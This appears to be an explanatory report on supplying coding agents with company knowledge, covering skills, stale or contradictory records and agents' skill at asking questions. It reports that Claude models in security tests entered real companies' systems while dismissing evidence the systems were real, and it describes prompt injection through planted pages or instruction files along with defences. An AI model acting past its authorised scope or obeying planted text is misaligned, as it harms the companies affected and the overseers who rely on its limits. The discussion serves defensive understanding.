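If the knowledge is a procedure, a team can write it up as a skill, which is a folder containing a text file called `SKILL.md` and sometimes scripts, templates and examples. The agent normally sees only the skill's name and a one-line description, and loads the full instructions when a task seems to call for them. The shop might have a skill for adding a discount that lists, in order, the steps for updating the checkout, the invoices and the customer emails.

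There is good evidence that skills can help. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without skills that people had written or selected. The skills had to provide expertise for a class of problems and could not contain the solution to the particular task. On average, they raised the share of solved tasks from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. The gain was smaller in software engineering (from 37.6% to 49.2%) than in natural science (from 42.0% to 70.8%), which the paper attributes to models already knowing more about programming from their training. Models would not have learned a company's private release procedure this way, so a skill for it might help more, but the benchmark does not test that.

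Three of the combinations also attempted the tasks with skills that the models had written themselves. These are the shares of tasks solved:

| Agent and model | No skills | Skills by the model | Skills from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Models may still be able to write useful procedures. The agents had to write the skills before anyone had done the task, and they were told not to solve it. At a company, an agent would more often write up a job it had just finished, and an expert could correct the result. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI attempts that the researchers examined, the second agent never opened or mentioned the skills. That also leaves part of the result unexplained, because ignored skills should not lower an agent's score. In some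 Claude Code runs, writing the skill used up effort that the agent needed for the task.

Results also vary between versions of SkillsBench. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, reports that in an earlier version, skills the models wrote themselves lowered the average by only 1.3 percentage points. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which studies how agents can improve their skills, notes that the tasks have changed since then, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. The three models in the table are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may write better skills.

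More instructions did not lead to larger gains. Agents gained 18 to 19 percentage points on tasks with one to three skills, but only about 10 on tasks with four or more. The longest skills added less than one point, although only five tasks had skills of that length. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills than without. Li, Liu and colleagues examined some of these cases and found skills that prescribed a needlessly heavy method or replaced a better approach the agent would otherwise have taken. Skills should therefore include guidance on when not to use them.

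A large library also makes it harder for the agent to find the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested this on 84 of the SkillsBench tasks. Agents did best when they were told to load all the right skills, worse when they had to decide for themselves whether to load them, and worse still when the five or so skills on offer included irrelevant ones. The researchers also had agents search a collection of about 34,000 skills. A company with 600 workflows falls between these two sizes, so it needs precise skill descriptions and should remove skills that nobody uses.

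### Notes from earlier sessions

Agents can also save what they learn as they work. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) lists notes, earlier fixes, skills and observations about a repository among the things they save. The harness stores these as text outside the model and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. Some systems let one developer's agent use what another's has learned. CQ, from Mozilla AI, does this with entries in a fixed format.

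In the shop, an agent that had taken half an hour to find the discount thread could save the rule and a link to the thread, so the next agent would need only one lookup. Saving notes is especially useful for knowledge that is tedious to recover, such as which of several similar error messages means that the test database is down.

But when a note is wrong, the next agent may rely on it instead of finding out the truth. In a SkillsBench task about calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan, the agent that wrote the skill assumed that the measurements were in millimetres. It recorded this as a "critical gotcha" and wrote a script that converted the units. In both attempts that the researchers examined, the second agent ran the script without checking the assumption. It did everything else correctly, but its answer was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The benchmark's makers later decided to accept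 the millimetre reading as well, which makes the example slightly weaker. Still, the second agent had no way to tell that the warning was based on a guess.

Other errors can enter an agent's notes in the same way. An agent may try two changes at once and credit the wrong one when the test passes. It may see that the shop's invoices round each item and save "round each item" as a rule for all of the shop's code, although only the invoices are exempt. It may also save a developer's instruction for one urgent release as a permanent one. Each note would look reasonable to a reader who did not know how it came about.

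A shared memory makes this worse, because every agent in the company can then repeat the mistake, and their work may look like independent confirmation of it. The shop can limit the damage by requiring each note to include its source, such as a message, a test result or a person's name, and to label any guesses. For example, a later agent can check the note "Coupon first, decided by the pricing manager, see thread" because it says where the decision was made. The owner of a note about prices or customer data should approve it before it becomes available to everyone.

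### Whether access to company records improves the work

There is no good controlled test of how access to a real company's chat, tickets or wiki affects an agent's code. The available evidence consists of several reports from companies with something to promote and some independent studies of related questions.

The closest thing to one is *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (Dillon and Varanasi, 2026), from Brief, a company that sells a system for retrieving product decisions. Dillon and Varanasi built a small web application, recorded 15 decisions about it in Brief and had Claude Code attempt eight tasks with and without the system. One task was to add a button for exporting data. To comply with a security standard, every export had to go through a function that logs it. The function was in the code, but nothing there showed that exports had to use it.

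Dillon and Varanasi scored the agent's work on how far it followed the team's decisions, giving more weight to serious ones. The agent earned an average of 19 of 41 points (46%) on its own and 39 (95%) with Brief, over three attempts at each task. It used Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Missing knowledge can't explain the whole gap, because the comparison was uneven. With Brief, the agent also wrote a detailed specification before it started and could get guidance during the work, which Dillon and Varanasi acknowledge probably contributed. It had up to 30 minutes per task, while the agent on its own had five and took about five on average, so many of the latter's attempts probably ran out of time. The agent on its own also consistently followed only five of the eight decisions that the detailed results list as visible in the code, although Dillon and Varanasi write that it followed all such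 decisions.

The search was also unusually easy. Brief contained only 26 records, including the relevant decisions and some invented customer requests and competitors. A real archive holds thousands of irrelevant messages, half-finished discussions and rejected proposals. The experiment makes it very plausible that agents follow a hidden decision more often once they have seen it, but it doesn't show how often they would find that decision in a normal company's records.

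GitLab's *Agentic coding is only as good as its context* (2026) describes the same agents fixing a bug, first with only the code and then with the ticket as well. With the ticket, the agents could take the requirements into account and link their pull request to the bug report. GitLab, which sells the platform that stores the tickets, claims fewer rounds of review but gives no figures.

The independent studies each cover part of the question. The wiki in Khatri's experiment probably contained few decisions that an agent couldn't work out for itself. SlackBench tests how well agents search a chat archive, but its tasks don't involve changing code.

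It takes a company fairly little effort to test whether its own records help a coding agent. It could collect 20 old changes that a reviewer corrected because of a ticket or a chat thread, then give the original requests to the same agent with and without access to the archive. It would have to allow the same time in both cases and hide every message written after the original request, so that the reviewer's correction doesn't appear in the search results. A developer who doesn't know which results came from the agent with archive access could then check whether it made the right decision in each case.

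## Outdated, contradictory and planted information

A search that finds the right chat thread can also find a wiki page with the opposite rule. Suppose the online shop's wiki page on checkout prices includes the line "Take off the loyalty percentage first, then the coupon." A developer copied this from the first suggestion in the discount thread an hour before the pricing manager rejected it, and nobody corrected the page. Last month someone fixed a broken link on the page, so the wiki lists it as recently edited. An agent that relies on the page will charge €62 for the €80 basket instead of €63.

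Access to more material can make an agent less safe. Without the wiki, the agent would have had to ask or guess, but once it finds an answer there, it has less reason to keep looking. Before relying on a page, the agent needs to know whether the page is current, whether its author had the authority to decide, and whether it applies to the task, but it often can't determine any of this from the text alone.

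Information can mislead an agent because it is outdated, contradicts other information, wrongly describes the agent's surroundings, or was written to cause harm.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

An outdated wiki page contributed to one of several outages on Amazon's retail website. The site had four high-severity incidents in a single week, according to Roytburg's Fortune article *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). During one, which lasted six hours, shoppers couldn't check out or see their account details or product prices. An outage on 2 March caused wrong delivery times and reportedly led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

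Press reports based on internal notes linked the incidents to AI. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a meeting on 10 March. According to Roytburg, the first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* relays a Business Insider report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. Tom's Hardware reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes.

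Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames the size of the outage on its own systems, which let one team's mistake affect too much. It also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI.

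The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. If an engineer makes a change by hand on an AI tool's advice, the code is not AI-written, but a colleague could still call it AI-assisted. The accounts do disagree about how many incidents AI contributed to. Amazon has the full records, but it sells AI coding tools and so has a reason to play down their role. The press had internal documents, but an early draft may contain a suspicion that the company later rejects. In its statement, Amazon did not say which outage the wiki page contributed to or what was wrong on the page.

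Even by Amazon's account, the AI tool's answer went through a person before it affected the website, and that person did not catch the mistake. It may have been hard to catch. Someone who opens an old wiki page can see its date and perhaps a reference to a system that no longer exists, but an AI tool's answer may leave out both.

### Outdated instructions and comments

Outdated lines are fairly common in instruction files. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran an existing documentation checker on 612 instruction files from 356 public repositories. The checker looks for names and paths that existed in the code when somebody first saved the file but no longer do. It flagged at least one such reference in 23.0% of the repositories. The figure is rough because only 32 of the 50 flagged references inspected were outdated, and the checker misses references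 that developers added to the file later. It flagged only 230 of 18,048 references, so most of what these files name still exists.

One wrong line can still matter if many tasks depend on it. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, took three outdated lines from active open-source projects and had agents fix 22 small bugs in the same code. They ran each task with the outdated line, with a corrected line and with the line deleted, using Claude Code with Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. These are the numbers of runs in which the agent used the outdated path:

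| Outdated instruction | Left in place | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test command | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| A procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| The location of some code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used an outdated line when the task led them to it. Every fix in the first project ended with running the tests, but no task in the third project needed the file named in the outdated line.

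The test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. The agents usually passed the output through a second command to shorten it, and that command reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the fix tested nothing. It then found the right tests and fixed the bug in all 40 runs, with only about two extra tool calls. These were easy bugs, though, and an agent with a wrong fix could mistake an empty test run for confirmation that the fix worked.

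Only 21 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path mentioned it in the final report. No agent in the 732 runs corrected an instruction file, so the next agent would make the same detour.

Outdated conventions do more damage, because they change the code the agent writes. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file contradicted the code, for example with an instruction to use `print()` where every module used a logging system. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rarely mentioned it, and in 20 of 80 runs it rewrote working code to match the outdated file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

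Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, tested whether a wrong standard is worse than none. The existing code always showed the better of two ways to do something. Agents wrote the better form in 100% of their choices when a written standard agreed with the code, in 33% when there was no standard, and in 0% when the standard asked for the worse form. One of the bad standards required agents to calculate money with fractions, although the code used whole cents. Agents do sometimes resist a bad rule, however. In Xu and Wu's study, Claude Code followed the outdated file in fewer than half of its choices about money.

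Both studies used purpose-built projects, but similar errors occur in ordinary work. *Codified Context* (2026), an account of using agents on a complex program, describes a combat specification that still referred to data fields the developers had replaced. An agent connected the damage calculation to the old fields. The code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing. Code comments can mislead in the same way. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) reports that comments generated from faulty code did not help models fix it and sometimes hindered them, because such comments describe the fault as intended behaviour.

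Information can even go out of date while the agent is working. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes an agent at another shop that read that orders of 100 or more qualified for free shipping. Someone then lowered the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent said it did not qualify, because the old figure was still in its context window. It should have reread the file just before answering.

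### Records that disagree

An agent that finds both the shop's wiki page and the chat thread still has to choose between them, and models often choose wrongly. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates 30 workplace projects in which old versions remain after a correction. Somebody might correct a figure in Slack and by email while the original stays in the team's notes. The software retrieved a fixed number of records for each question and gave them to the model. On questions where sources conflicted, the best of ten models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 36.3% of the time with 10 records and 55.2% with 50.

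More material therefore helped, probably because the 50 records included the correction more often. But when the records contained no answer and the model should have said so, at least six of the ten models did worse with 50 records than with 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 87.4% to 74.7%, although GPT-5.6 Sol improved. Newer models may do better on both kinds of question.

Outdated documents can make answers worse even when the search also returns the current ones, according to a 2025 experiment cited in *BlindToChange* (2026). *KC-Bench*, by Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), tests how agents handle conflicts between outdated and current information. In 74 of its tasks, a personal assistant has an expired and a current record for the same person, and the user asks for the expired one. The assistant should notice the conflict before it contacts anybody. Nine models had success rates between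 23% and 80% on these tasks. They included GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2 but none of the strongest models of late 2026.

### False descriptions of the agent's surroundings

An agent also depends on what people tell it about its environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during security tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online.

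Anthropic's first report, in July, treated the cases mainly as operational failures in which the models had believed a false description. The September assessment found this explanation too generous, because the models had seen considerable evidence that the systems were real and tended to dismiss it or interpret it in ways that let them carry on. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Another stopped once it realised it was not in a simulation.

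The tests asked for attacks and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But a company can easily give an agent a false description by accident. For example, the checkout's configuration file might label the database "test" although it holds live customer records. An agent that reads this label may dismiss a table full of plausible names and addresses as realistic sample data.

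Better evidence might not be enough to correct the agent, so the company should make sure the description is true. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. In the shop, somebody should check which system the credential gives access to before an agent gets it, and the permissions should limit the agent even if the label is wrong.

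### Planted instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text where an agent will read it, such as on a web page, and words it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This works because an agent cannot reliably tell information from commands. The user's request, a wiki page and a stranger's comment all reach the model as text in one context window.

Training models to rank instructions above tool output makes injection harder, but that ranking is a learned tendency and can fail. It also can't be absolute, because an agent that refused to do anything mentioned in a document would be safe from injection but nearly useless. If a bug report contains steps for reproducing the fault, for example, the agent should try them. Xu and Wu note that agents also carry out steps suggested in a tool's error message when no instruction covers the matter.

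The training gives little protection if somebody plants text in AGENTS.md, because the model receives that file as instructions. Anyone who can edit the file has more influence over the agent than someone who can only post in the team's chat.

A planted page also differs from an outdated one because its writer can easily imitate signs of a reliable source, such as a recent date and a confident tone. The agent, or the software that retrieves the page for it, therefore has to rely on information that the writer can't alter, such as the wiki's record of who made an edit.

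### How the shop could settle the conflict

Each of the usual remedies would deal with the wiki page in a different way.

| Remedy | What would happen in the shop | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | The page lists the pricing manager, who gets both versions from the agent and corrects the page | The owner has left, or the agent never finds the thread and sees no conflict |
| A review date | The pricing manager has never confirmed the page, so the agent does not rely on it despite last month's edit | The rule changes the day after a review |
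| A link to the source | The agent opens the developer's message and finds the pricing manager's reply below it | The agent does not follow the link, or has no access to the channel |
| An order of precedence | The instruction file puts the pricing manager's decisions above any document on prices, so the thread wins | The order ranks wiki pages above chat messages |
| Limits on editing | Only the pricing team can publish pricing rules, so the developer's suggestion never gets onto the page | The pricing team makes the mistake itself |

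The best evidence supports telling the agent which source takes precedence. Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex stopped rewriting working code, and both agents reported the conflicts they found in every run.

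However, the documentation was the outdated source in all 40 projects. In the shop, the written rule to round once is correct, but the old files still round each item. Xu and Wu's sentence could lead an agent working in one of those files to copy the old rounding. It also would not help with the order of the discounts, because no code combines them yet. A team should state which source agents should follow on each subject.

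Simple general rules are also risky. "The newest source wins" would favour the wiki page because a link on it was repaired last month. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes this trap in its test questions, where recent Slack messages contradict the official policy. Its method gives chat messages less authority than wiki pages and policy documents. That is sensible for rumours, but in the shop it would select the developer's mistake over the manager's decision. The agent should give more weight to what was said by whoever had the right to decide, wherever they wrote it.

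Recording when a fact is valid works better than recording when it was last edited. *NuggetIndex*, a retrieval system from 2026, stores each fact with a period of validity and a status such as active or contested. In a test on Wikipedia's revision histories, 93.1% of the facts it retrieved were valid at the time in question, 9.1 percentage points more than with an ordinary search. It also cut the share of answers with inconsistent facts by 55%. But Wikipedia keeps a dated record of every change, while in a company somebody has to notice that a fact has expired and mark it.

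A fixed review date can come months too late, so Jarmak recommends giving each rule in an instruction file a review trigger as well as an owner and a reason. The trigger can be an event, such as a change to the checkout code. Software can do some of the checking. The project in *Codified Context* has a hook that warns the agent at the start of a session if code has changed but its specification has not. Treude and Baltes suggest running their kind of check automatically with the tests. Such checks would have caught the missing test folder in Mehtiyev and colleagues' study, but they can't catch the wrong discount order because it doesn't refer to anything in the code.

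Contradictory definitions need an owner who can settle them. Thoughtworks gives the example of finance and sales departments that define "active customer" differently, so an agent cannot find out which definition to use by searching. It recommends that business departments own their definitions instead of leaving them to the IT department, and that teams be able to trace an agent's wrong decision back to the text behind it. The advice is reasonable, but none of these studies measured whether naming owners improves agents' work.

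Limiting who can edit what an agent reads is the main protection against planted text, because it does not depend on the model's judgement. A team should review changes to instruction files and skills as carefully as changes to code. It can't restrict every source, since customers need to submit bug reports and an agent may need to read them. The harness can label such text as coming from outside, and the company can restrict what the agent can do after reading it.

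The shop should also correct the wiki page rather than delete it. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' study, Sonnet needed as many tool calls when the test command was missing as when it was outdated, and some agents guessed the old folder even after the researchers deleted the line. If the shop deleted its page, an agent could still find the developer's suggestion in the thread and stop reading there. The shop could write on the corrected page: "Coupon first, then loyalty discount. Decided by the pricing manager in this thread. Review this page whenever the discount code changes."

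## Recognising a gap and asking a person

Correcting the wiki page settles the order of the online shop's two discounts, but only the pricing manager knows the 25% limit, so an agent has to ask. That takes four steps:

1. Notice that information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory.
2. Judge that reading, searching or testing won't settle the matter.
3. Ask a question that somebody can answer.
4. Use the answer correctly.

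An agent that fails to recognise a gap fills it with a guess, often without realising it is guessing, and its final report looks like that of an agent that had nothing to ask. Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal the difference either, because a lucky guess scores as well as an informed choice.

### HiL-Bench and the Ask-F1 score

HiL-Bench, which the data company Scale AI published in April 2026, tests whether agents ask when they need to. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 150 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 database tasks from the BIRD benchmark. In a database task, the agent must answer a question by writing a query in SQL, the usual language for databases. Experts then changed each task to contain three to five blockers, which are gaps or conflicts that prevent a correct solution until somebody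 resolves them.

Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% involve missing information. For example, one task requires the number of "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", a region that people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on schools in northern California that names schools in southern California.

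Reviewers rejected any blocker that an agent could resolve by guessing or searching. This ruled out blockers whose answer was a common default, such as retrying a failed request three times. Each blocker also had to have one exact answer that gave no clue to the other blockers.

Many blockers become visible only after the agent has started work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the database and the business documents, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent that asks all its questions before looking at anything would therefore miss most of the blockers.

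The agent asks a simulated colleague its questions. An older language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the agent gets the exact answer. Otherwise, it gets the reply "irrelevant question". Very broad questions fail, and if a question covers several blockers, the agent gets the answer to only one.

The agents attempted the tasks under three conditions: with no way to ask, with all the missing information supplied at the start, and with the simulated colleague available. According to Scale Labs' web page of current results, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the agents' instructions mention the colleague and tell them to ask when they can't find something out for themselves. The main measure is pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts.

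A second score, Ask-F1, measures the questions themselves. It combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that were relevant, with recall, the share of blockers that the questions resolved:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This kind of average stays low if either number is low. Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. An agent that asked only one question, which resolved a blocker, would have 100% precision, 20% recall and an Ask-F1 of 33%.

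| Tasks and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
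| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |

These figures come from the paper's results table; the paper's text gives slightly different ones. All four models did worse on software. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about general programming practice that they fall back on a common pattern, even when it is wrong for the task. The gap is easier to recognise when a database question uses an undefined business term.

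### Why the scores fell so far

Claude Opus 4.6's score on software tasks fell from 69.1% to 9.4%, but much of the drop comes from how Scale built the benchmark. The model still resolved about a third of the blockers by asking useful questions.

Scale kept a task only if the reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model came close to 90% with full information. This makes sense for a test of asking, but it means the results can't show how often missing information causes failures in ordinary work, where many gaps have a sensible default or don't matter at all.

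An agent also has to resolve every blocker to solve a task. Suppose a task has four blockers and the agent has the same chance of resolving each one, independently of the others. If it makes no other mistakes, its chances of solving the task are:

| Chance of resolving each blocker | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| 60% | 13.0% | 34.1% |
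| 80% | 41.0% | 79.4% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 95.9% |

From Claude's recall and the average number of blockers per task, this simple calculation predicts a pass@3 of about 7% on software and 37% on databases, close to the measured 9.4% and 39.3%. Claude's moderate recall is therefore enough to explain its low scores. The calculation also comes within three percentage points for Gemini, and for both GPT models on software. But it underestimates the GPT models on databases, predicting less than 1% for each, when GPT-5.4 solved 17.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 5.3%. The calculation assumes that each blocker has the same, independent chance of being resolved, but perhaps these models resolved every blocker in some tasks and none in many others.

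Whether the strict scoring suits a company depends on whether someone will catch the agent's remaining mistakes. An agent that resolved three gaps out of four has still saved time if a reviewer will catch the one wrong assumption that remains. Without that check, the shop charges too little, even if the other three answers were good. The scoring is also generous in one way, because it allows three attempts at each task. A company usually wants one version of a change, and it can't pick the correct one out of three unless somebody already knows the missing facts. In the table, an agent that resolves 80% of blockers solves 79% of tasks in three attempts but only 41% in one.

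The benchmark may also make gaps too easy to recognise. Its rules exclude any requirement that no reasonable engineer would think to consider, so there is usually something to notice, such as an undefined word or a pair of conflicting sentences. Companies, however, have many requirements that would surprise a reasonable engineer.

### Newer models ask better

The models in the paper date from early 2026, and their successors score much higher. On 5 December 2026, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra had 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 had 59.0%. These scores appear to be pass@3 for software and database tasks combined. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% on that measure in the paper.

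Part of the increase may come from a change in the test. The same list shows Claude Opus 4.6 at 38.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 35.3%. Gemini scored 20% in the paper, and the list doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5.4's score hardly changed. Scale has also made 200 of the 300 tasks public, so newer models might have seen some of them in training. But Fable 5.2's score is still about double the 38.3% listed for Opus 4.6.

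Coding agents are still worse at asking questions than at programming. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on the full version of SWE-Bench Pro V2, where the tasks are well specified, but the model's HiL-Bench score is 57.0%. The two tests use different harnesses and HiL-Bench includes database tasks, but these differences can hardly explain a 42-point gap. The HiL-Bench ranking also doesn't follow general ability very closely, since MiniMax M3.1 Flash scored 65.7%, ahead of both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A company that wants an agent to ask good questions should therefore test for that directly.

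### Three ways of failing to ask

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify how the earlier models failed in more than 3,600 runs. The patterns differed by model family.

The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs. They asked between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task, and the option to ask barely changed how they failed. In one database task, GPT-5.4 used the column `economic_resilience` as a measure of "stable economic conditions", even though it had a document stating that the column didn't exist in the live database. A model that makes up an answer like this doesn't recognise the gap, so it doesn't ask anyone about it.

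Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing problems than at acting on them. In a group of 20 failed database runs where it could have asked for help, it submitted eight answers despite clear evidence that they were wrong. On software tasks, it asked for help an average of 4.7 times per task, but only about a quarter of its questions were relevant.

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. Without the simulated colleague, it often explored the database without ever running the decisive query. With the colleague, it usually ran one, though it was often wrong. On software tasks, it asked fewer questions and showed no such improvement.

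An agent can also ask a person too late or too early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examines what agents do when a fault in their environment interrupts a repair. An agent might keep trying after it has enough evidence that it can't get past the obstacle, or it might hand the task to a person when it could still complete the task itself. An instruction to "ask more" would reduce the first error but make the second worse.

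### Teaching agents to notice gaps

*Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025), an early approach, used a separate small classifier to decide when to ask, based on how clear a programming request was. If the request was unclear, a second small model, trained on about 10,000 examples, wrote questions for the user. Student raters preferred its questions to those of the untrained model in 68% of cases for precision and focus. But the classifier saw only the request and the user's replies, so it could not have found a gap that appears only in the code.

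Another method, ClarifyGPT, has a model write several programs from the same request and compares what they do. If they behave differently, the request is probably ambiguous. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this produces many unnecessary questions, whereas agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary ones. CONTRA therefore collects many possible questions and filters them before the agent asks any. It did better than the other methods on a benchmark of unclear programming problems, with all four coding agents tested.

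At the shop, comparing programs would probably reveal the question about the order of the discounts, because some programs would charge €63 for the €80 basket and others €62. It would probably not reveal the 25% limit, because if every program left the limit out, they would all make the same mistake.

Training can also reward a model for asking useful questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model based on scores for its attempts. Each question that targeted a blocker earned the model 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated question lost it 0.1. At the end, the model earned up to one more point, depending on the share of blockers it had asked about. They trained the model on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 others.

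After training, the model's questions were more precise, resolved more blockers and led to more solved tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve itself.

Part of this result may have a simpler explanation. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three blockers, so a model could do better just by learning that something is always missing. In a company, where many requests are clear enough, that habit would interrupt people with needless questions. A test that included complete tasks would show whether the model had learned to recognise when information is missing or just to ask every time.

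### Questions that somebody can answer

Noticing the right gap helps little if the person asked can't answer the question. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this with 500 bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-5 rewrite each one to leave out certain kinds of information, such as the error message or the expected behaviour. GPT-5 also played the user, answering questions from the full version. A question counted as answerable if the full version contained the answer and the shortened version did not.

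Answerable questions tended to ask for something specific that a user can see or do. A user can share an error log, say which version of Python is installed, or run a command and copy the output. Hardly any user can explain the order in which the program's internal components run. For one shortened report about unwanted spaces in a PDF, GPT-5 asked whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting system's internal "glue", while a smaller, specially trained model asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output.

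That model, CLARITI, has 8 billion parameters and does nothing but write questions. Its training rewarded questions that the report didn't already answer, that fitted the particular report, that the user could answer, and that concerned information likely to affect success. A separate coding agent then received the answers and attempted the repair. These are the results on 250 of the shortened reports:

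| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 differed by only three solved tasks, so they were about equally useful, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. It recovered three quarters of the success the agent had lost because of the missing information.

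When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, almost as low as with no questions. They suspect that unanswerable questions clutter the context window. Only about 37% of the questions from the full version of CLARITI were answerable, so it could still improve a lot. That share could be higher or lower with real users, who may know more or less than they wrote in a report. The coding agent, Seed OSS 36B, was also much weaker than current ones, and the user could reply only once.

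It also matters whether an agent asks its questions together or one at a time. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven agents on small programming problems with a missing goal, a missing constraint or a vague term. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing constraints and took about 1.5 exchanges on average to clarify one, because it tended to put related questions into a single message. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and took 2.4 exchanges, because it often noticed the next gap only after the user had answered. For a busy person, one message with three short questions is probably easier than three interruptions. HiL-Bench would give only one answer to such a message, so agents that train on it could learn to ask their questions one at a time.

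### From the answer to the code

In October 2026, researchers from two universities and the freelance platform Upwork published a benchmark that follows the agent through all four steps. *SWE-CLAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on real Upwork jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request for new software and can question a simulated client who knows all the requirements. A second model checks each reply before the agent sees it. When the agent decides it knows enough, it ends the conversation and writes the software.

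Two of the nine models also attempted the tasks without questions and with the complete requirements. These are the shares of tasks solved:

| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

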